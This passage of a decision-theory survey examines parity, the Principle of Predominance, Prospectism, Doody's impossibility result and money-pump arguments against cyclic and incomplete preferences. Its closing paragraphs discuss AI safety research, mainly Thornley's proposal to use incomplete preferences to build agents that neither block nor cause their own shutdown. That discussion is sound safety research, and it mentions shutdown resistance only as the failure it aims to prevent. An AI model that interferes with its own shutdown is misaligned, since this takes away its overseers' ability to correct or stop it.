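Francis and Gustafsson hold that any reason to favour one gamble over another must rest on the features that make its outcomes preferable, such as pay or fulfilment in the choice between careers. Once you have counted all those features, on their view, the outcomes' overall ranking gives you no further reason. They call it an "overall-ranking fetish" to care about that ranking too. With this label, they turn Schoenfield's complaint about expected value against her own side.

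They do not discuss Pay or Roll, but their reasoning carries over to it easily. You care about skiing, the beach and money.

| What you care about | In favour of M | In favour of L− |
|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1/12 chance that only M lets you ski | 1/12 chance that only L− lets you ski |
| The beach | 1/12 chance that only M takes you to the beach | 1/12 chance that only L− takes you to the beach |
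| Money | 5/6 chance of 10 cents more (worth 8.3 cents) | 1/6 chance of 90 cents more (worth 15 cents) |

The holidays balance, and L− does better on money. The table already includes the extra 10 cents, which is all that makes M's outcome better when the die shows 2 or more. It also includes a loss that Doody's two reasons leave out, since choosing M leaves you 90 cents worse off when the die shows 1. The only reason you don't rank M's outcome lower in that case is that you also get a different holiday, and the parity between the holidays hides the loss.

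Suppose you will get the holiday in the Larger box however the die lands, and you can add either 90 cents for certain or a dollar unless the die shows 1. The gamble will probably leave you better off, yet on the same assumptions about money and risk you should take the 90 cents. So an option can be impermissible even though it will probably turn out better. Pay or Roll differs only in that an unlucky roll also switches your holiday. Since you do not know which holiday is in which box, you have no reason to want the switch, and it is odd that the switch should make the gamble acceptable.

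This is a good answer to the charge of weightlessness. Doody's two statements are true and natural to say, but a Prospectist can treat them as partial summaries of reasons she has already counted. She would then expect them to add nothing when she compares M with L*.

The table does not prove that choosing M is irrational. It adds up the chances of skiing across heads and tails, does the same for the beach, and only then combines the results. Someone who cares how whole outcomes compare in the actual world may accept the first two sums and reject the last step. She can say she is choosing between holidays, not collecting separate amounts of skiing and sunshine, and that she knows she will not end up with something she likes less. The Prospectist still has to say that you must pay for an option you know is no better than the free one and is probably worse. Francis and Gustafsson make that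 verdict easier to understand, but some people will still find it hard to accept.

They also press Doody from the other direction, remarking that his reasons for permitting M seem equally good reasons for preferring it, a conclusion he does not want to draw.

### The impossibility result

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody uses a larger version of Pay or Roll to show that several plausible principles conflict. He replaces the Principle of Predominance with one about preference, the Never Worse, Likely Better Principle. Under this principle, if one option is never worse than another and more than 50% likely to be better, you are not rationally required to prefer the other.

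The result also uses Orthogonal Equipoise, the premise about balanced chances in the two-button argument. Suppose you own the Regular box, still unopened, and someone offers you either a dollar or a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. You do not know which holiday you have, but it will be the same one whether you take the dollar or the ticket. If the ticket loses, the dollar is better by $1, and if it wins, the ticket is better by $99. Since 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99, the chances balance and you should be indifferent.

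The other premises are the weak dominance principle and three forms of transitivity, for preference, indifference and a mixture of the two. In this version, the Larger box contains an extra $20 and the fee is $2.50. Doody calls the Larger box minus the fee L±. He compares it with M through two intermediate options, the Regular box with a guaranteed $17 (R+$17) and the Regular box with a five-sixths chance of $20.25 (a new R*).

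| | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 | Average money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L± | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | $17.50 |
| R+$17 | B + $17 | B + $17 | A + $17 | A + $17 | $17.00 |
| R* | B | B + $20.25 | A | A + $20.25 | $16.88 |
| M | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 | $16.67 |

1. You should prefer L± to R+$17. This is Vacation Boxes again, with $17 added to every prize and a sweetening of 50 cents, so the two-button argument applies.
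2. You should prefer R+$17 to R*. A five-sixths chance of $20.25 is worth $16.875 to you, so by Orthogonal Equipoise you should be indifferent between R* and the Regular box with $16.875. A certain $17 is better than that in every state.
3. You should prefer R* to M. Lower the possible bonus in R* to $20 for a moment, and split each option into a part that can give you the beach holiday and a part that can give you the ski holiday.

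| | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach part of R* | B | B + $20 | nothing | nothing |
| Beach part of M | B | nothing | nothing | B + $20 |
| Ski part of R* | nothing | nothing | A | A + $20 |
| Ski part of M | nothing | A + $20 | A | nothing |

The two beach parts differ only in whether B + $20 comes with heads or with tails, and the chances are equal, so you should be indifferent between them. The same is true of the ski parts. Since you can replace one part at a time, you should be indifferent between M and R* with its lower bonus. Restoring the missing 25 cents makes R* better when the die shows 2 or more and leaves it the same when the die shows 1. By weak dominance, you should prefer R* to the version with the lower bonus, and therefore to M.

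The three steps and the transitivity of preference together imply that you should prefer L± to M. But M is never worse than L± and is better with probability 5/6, so the Never Worse, Likely Better Principle implies that you don't have to. These conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the premises is false.

In a review of *Value Incommensurability*, the collection containing Doody's chapter, Wang and Brown (2023) doubt the proof because they find Orthogonal Equipoise insufficiently rigorous and because the argument also assumes that you value money linearly and are neutral about risk. People without those attitudes could perhaps satisfy all the principles, but Doody presents the principles as requirements on everyone. If it is rational to have those attitudes together with incomplete preferences, one such person is enough to produce the conflict.

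Wang and Brown also question the transitivity of indifference. You may be indifferent between two cups of tea that differ by a single grain of sugar, but not between a cup with no sugar and one with a thousand grains. This is a serious objection to the general principle, but it less clearly affects Doody's proof, where the indifference comes from exactly balanced chances rather than from differences too small to taste.

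Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance can reach a similar conflict without these assumptions. Suppose there are two options and five equally likely states, and that adding about three dollars to either holiday leaves the two holidays on a par.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A + $3 | A + $2 | A + $1 | A | B |
| Y | A + $2.01 | A + $1.01 | A + $0.01 | B + $0.01 | A + $3.01 |

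X is better than Y in the first three states and on a par with it in the other two, so X is never worse and is 60% likely to be better. But Y offers the same five outcomes as X in a different order, with a cent added to each, so Y stochastically dominates X. Under the Never Worse, Likely Better Principle, you need not prefer Y, even though stochastic dominance requires you to. The Principle of Predominance is weaker than the Never Worse Principle, but it also conflicts with stochastic dominance because it permits you to choose X.

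Doody thinks the most promising responses to his result are to reject the Never Worse, Likely Better Principle or to reject transitivity. Prospectists have to reject the principle, and he says they need to explain why it seems right, since the objections to the Never Worse Principle may not apply to it. The 90 cents that is hidden by parity in Pay or Roll is a plausible start on that explanation. Doody advises defenders of the Never Worse Principle to reject transitivity instead, but doing so brings the risk of money pumps.

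## Does the principle expose an agent to money pumps?

The worry about money pumps also arises for the Principle of Predominance, even though the principle is only about what you may choose. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) holds that if a series of trades leaves you paying for something you could have kept for free, this counts against your rationality only if you knew in advance which offers were coming, because anyone can lose to a trader who knows more than they do.

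A money pump is forcing if rationality requires you to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but you could also rationally refuse at some step. Doody's defence of his principle depends on this difference.

### Three gambles in a circle

Francis and Gustafsson describe three gambles on three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
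| G1 | A + $1 | B | A |
| G2 | A | A + $1 | B |
| G3 | B | A | A + $1 |

In state 1, G1 gives you the ski holiday with a dollar and G2 gives you the ski holiday without one. In the other two states their outcomes are on a par, so G1 predominates over G2. For the same reason, G2 predominates over G3 and G3 predominates over G1. (Bader had tried to construct a circle like this, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that one of his comparisons fails.)

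Suppose you own G1, and a trader offers you G3 for it, then G2 for G3, and finally G1 for G2. She charges 10 cents for each trade.

| What you hold | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, at the start | A + $1 | B | A |
| G3, after one trade | B − $0.10 | A − $0.10 | A + $0.90 |
| G2, after two trades | A − $0.20 | A + $0.80 | B − $0.20 |
| G1, after three trades | A + $0.70 | B − $0.30 | A − $0.30 |

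Each row predominates over the one above it, provided the holidays stay on a par when their prices differ by $1.10. But the last row is 30 cents worse than the first in every state.

Strong Competitiveness requires you to make each of these trades when you consider it on its own, because the new gamble predominates over your only alternative. Doody considers this a decisive reason to reject the principle. A simpler reason he gives is that the principle would require you to choose one option over another because of a minute chance that it is very slightly better, even if the two are almost certainly on a par.

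You could escape this particular pump by looking ahead. If you know that you would accept the third trade, you can see that the second would lead you back to G1 with 30 cents missing, so you stop at G3. But Gustafsson shows that other pumps work against people with cyclic preferences who look ahead. With these gambles, the trader could make three offers, and accepting any of them would end the series:

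1. Pay 10 cents to keep G1.
2. Swap G1 for G2 for free.
3. Swap G1 for G3 for free.

Under Strong Competitiveness, you would have to accept the third offer if you reached it. So at the second offer you are in effect choosing between G2 and G3, and you must take G2. At the first offer you are then choosing between G1 minus 10 cents and G2, and you must take G1 minus 10 cents. You therefore pay 10 cents to keep G1, which you could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

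Prospectism avoids both pumps. Each of the three gambles gives you a one-third chance of each outcome (A + $1, A or B), so they have the same expected utility under every completion of your preferences. Prospectism therefore permits you to swap them for free, but not to pay for a swap.

### Does a permission lead to a requirement?

The Principle of Predominance permits each of the three trades that cost 10 cents, so it permits you to lose 30 cents. Doody replies that this is much less serious than being required to lose it. Under Strong Competitiveness, you can't do everything rationality requires without ending up worse off, whereas his principle allows you to turn down any or all of the trades.

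Doody adds that anyone with incomplete preferences already faces this danger. If B is on a par with both A+ and A, you may trade A+ for B and then B for A, although you prefer A+ to A. Someone who accepts that incomplete preferences can be rational therefore cannot reject the Principle of Predominance merely because it permits a losing series of trades.

This reply depends on keeping the permission separate from a preference. If Francis and Gustafsson are right that Doody's reasons for choosing M in Pay or Roll are equally good reasons to prefer it, his reasoning supports what they call Strict Statewise Maximality, which requires you to prefer any option that predominates over another. Your preferences among the three gambles would then be cyclic, and the money pump would be forcing.

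Doody can answer that you also have a reason to pay in Pay or Roll, since you are sure of getting 90 cents. You can have good reasons to choose M without having enough reason to prefer it. But this answer is harder to give for the three gambles. Their prospects are identical, so without a fee they give you no reason to choose G2 over G1. Yet G1 might turn out better than G2 and cannot turn out worse.

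Doody's argument about weightless reasons makes the difficulty worse. If knowing that M might turn out better than L* and cannot turn out worse should decide the choice between them, the same kind of knowledge should also favour G1 over G2, G2 over G3 and G3 over G1. Someone who must always do what she has most reason to do would then have to make every trade in the cycle, at least if the fee were small enough.

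One could avoid this problem by saying that these reasons can make an option permissible but never required. This would preserve Doody's verdict in Pay or Roll, and it fits his remark that a genuine reason must be able to do one or the other. But it would weaken his comparison of M with L*. Prospectism already permits both options, so a reason that can only make an option permissible would make no difference there.

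### A theory built on Weak Link

A theory that respects Weak Link agrees with Prospectism about Vacation Boxes but permits you to choose M in Pay or Roll. Doody shows in a footnote that such a theory leads to intransitive preferences, even though it might seem to combine the best of both sides.

In Doody's example, the Larger box (L) comes with an extra $2, say. You can add either a dollar or a lottery ticket to the Regular box. The ticket's chance of winning a million dollars is so small that you would rather have the dollar.

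| | Heads, ticket loses | Heads, ticket wins | Tails, ticket loses | Tails, ticket wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | A + $2 | A + $2 | B + $2 | B + $2 |
| Regular box with dollar | B + $1 | B + $1 | A + $1 | A + $1 |
| Regular box with ticket | B | B + $1,000,000 | A | A + $1,000,000 |

The theory gives three verdicts:

- You should prefer L to the Regular box with the dollar. The Regular box never does better, and you have no reason to take it.
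- You should prefer the Regular box with the dollar to the Regular box with the ticket, since the holiday is the same and you prefer the dollar.
- You should not prefer L to the Regular box with the ticket. If the ticket loses, the two prizes are on a par. If it wins, you prefer the million dollars and whichever holiday comes with it.

The theory violates transitivity, which would require you to prefer L to the Regular box with the ticket. Doody also finds it odd that adding something you want to the Regular box seems to make it worse. He takes this as an initial reason to disagree with Prospectism about Vacation Boxes too, though he warns that theories that do so have their own problems.

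A trader could exploit these preferences. Suppose you own L and make a permissible swap for the Regular box with the ticket. The trader then offers to replace the ticket with a dollar for a 10-cent fee. You prefer 90 cents to the ticket, so you accept and end up with something you like less than L. This pump is non-forcing because you could have refused the first swap. If you look ahead, you will refuse it, since you know you would accept the second trade.

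### Pumps against incomplete preferences

Doody's comparison with ordinary incomplete preferences helps him only if it is rational to have them. Prospectists need the same assumption, and they face a pump of their own. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, shows that their view permits a series of choices that you know in advance will lead to a sure loss. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, sets out the three trades:

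1. You swap A+ for B, which is permissible because some completion ranks B above A+.
2. You swap B for A, which is permissible because a different completion ranks A above B.
3. You pay a small sum to swap A for A+, which you prefer.

You now have A+ again, but less money. Peterson concludes that we should reject Prospectism, since no theory of rationality should permit this. His argument would also count against the Principle of Predominance, so a Prospectist cannot use it against Doody without giving up her own view.

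Kaivanto tries to rescue Prospectism by counting how many completions rank each option first. If you rank A+ above A and there are no ties, there are three possible rankings of A+, A and B. A+ comes first in two of them and B in one, so you should refuse the first trade. However, the result depends on which third option you include. If you replace A with a beach holiday that is a dollar worse than B, B comes first in two of the three rankings. It is hard to see why an option you aren't being offered should determine your choice between skiing and the beach.

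Peterson mentions another remedy, which he credits to Nicolas Espinoza. Under this rule, you should swap what you have only for an option that is better or exactly as good. The rule would stop you from trading A+ for B, but it makes your choice depend on which holiday you already own.

Gustafsson wants to show that incomplete preferences are themselves irrational. He starts with a simpler case, in which you own A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A−, which is A minus a little money. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but making both leaves you with A− when you could have kept A. This pump is non-forcing, and Gustafsson concedes that it would be a poor way to exploit anyone, because you might stop at B.

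He argues that making the first swap is nevertheless irrational. If you make both swaps, at least one must be irrational, since it would be strange for a series of choices to be irrational when no single choice in it was. The second swap can't be irrational, because by then A is gone and you have no preference between B and A−, so the first must be. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what you actually do later, so the first swap is irrational even if you stop at B.

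This gives him a rule of precaution, under which you should not give up an option if doing so might leave you with a worse version of it and cannot lead to anything you prefer to that worse version. The rule protects you from the simple money pump, but he uses it to build a forcing money pump. Suppose you own the ski holiday and will receive up to four offers, which stop once you accept one.

| Offer | What you get if you accept |
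|---|---|
| 1 | Ski holiday, minus $1 |
| 2 | Ski holiday, minus $2 |
| 3 | Beach holiday |
| 4 | Beach holiday, minus $1 |
| None | Ski holiday |

At the fourth offer, you might rationally accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave you with the beach holiday minus a dollar, and it could not get you anything you prefer to the beach holiday. So by the rule of precaution, you accept it. At the second offer, your choice is then between the ski holiday minus $2 and the beach holiday, and you might rationally take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost you $2 and could not get you anything you prefer to the ski holiday minus $1. So you accept the first offer and pay a dollar for a holiday you could have kept for free.

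Like Gustafsson's pumps against people with cyclic preferences who look ahead, this argument assumes that your earlier choices should affect what you do now only by determining which options remain. It also needs assumptions specific to incomplete preferences. One is that if you still have no preference between two options after one is made slightly worse, there is some slight worsening of the other that would also leave you without a preference. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones, so they think it is consistent to condemn cyclic preferences while allowing, for the sake of argument, that incomplete preferences may be rational.

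Gustafsson also answers the worry that no finite mind could have complete preferences. A calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a procedure for finding each one. Similarly, you could have complete preferences by having a procedure for ranking any two options. So completeness is possible for us, but it doesn't follow that someone torn between skiing and the beach is making a mistake.

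### Rules for a series of choices

You can avoid Gustafsson's pump by letting your earlier choices guide your later ones. One simple way is to follow the Caprice Rule, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed for artificial agents. The rule forbids choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. At the fourth offer, you would refuse the beach holiday minus a dollar because you had just refused the same holiday without the loss. You would then not need to take precautions at the third offer or pay a dollar at the first.

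Gustafsson objects that an option you have turned down and can no longer get should not matter to you, because it is a sunk cost. But if your remaining options are on a par, using your past choices to decide between them never makes you act against a preference, so the rule is reasonable for someone with incomplete preferences.

Some people who work on AI safety claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Thornley responds in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments do not prove this, because they rely on assumptions that may be false. Sami Petersen develops a related rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, under which an agent considers whole plans and may follow any that was acceptable at the outset. He argues that such an agent can keep its incomplete preferences and still avoid any series of actions it could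 foresee would leave it worse off.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that such an agent will behave as if its preferences were complete once it has chosen a plan. Petersen replies that an agent who picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again, so we cannot infer that it prefers B. But Wentworth is more concerned with what the agent will do after choosing a plan.

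Their disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design agents that do not resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the aim as an agent that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown but still pursues its goals effectively when left running. Thornley's account of why this is difficult assumes that the agent does not mind whether it tries to interfere with the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions that assumption. An agent that cared about human preferences probably would mind.

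The Principle of Predominance applies to single choices, so you can combine it with a rule for a series of choices. In the circle of three gambles, the last trade would give you G1 minus 30 cents after you had turned down G1. The Caprice Rule forbids that trade, and the Principle of Predominance lets you refuse it. Strong Competitiveness would require you to accept it, so you could not also follow the Caprice Rule.

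Intransitive preferences are harder to protect in this way. Doody argues in his article on transitivity that the money-pump argument against them is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences. The lottery ticket example suggests one reason. If you have swapped L for the Regular box with the ticket, the Caprice Rule forbids exchanging the ticket for 90 cents, because you would end up with something you like less than L. But you prefer the 90 cents to the ticket, so this time following the rule means acting against a current preference.
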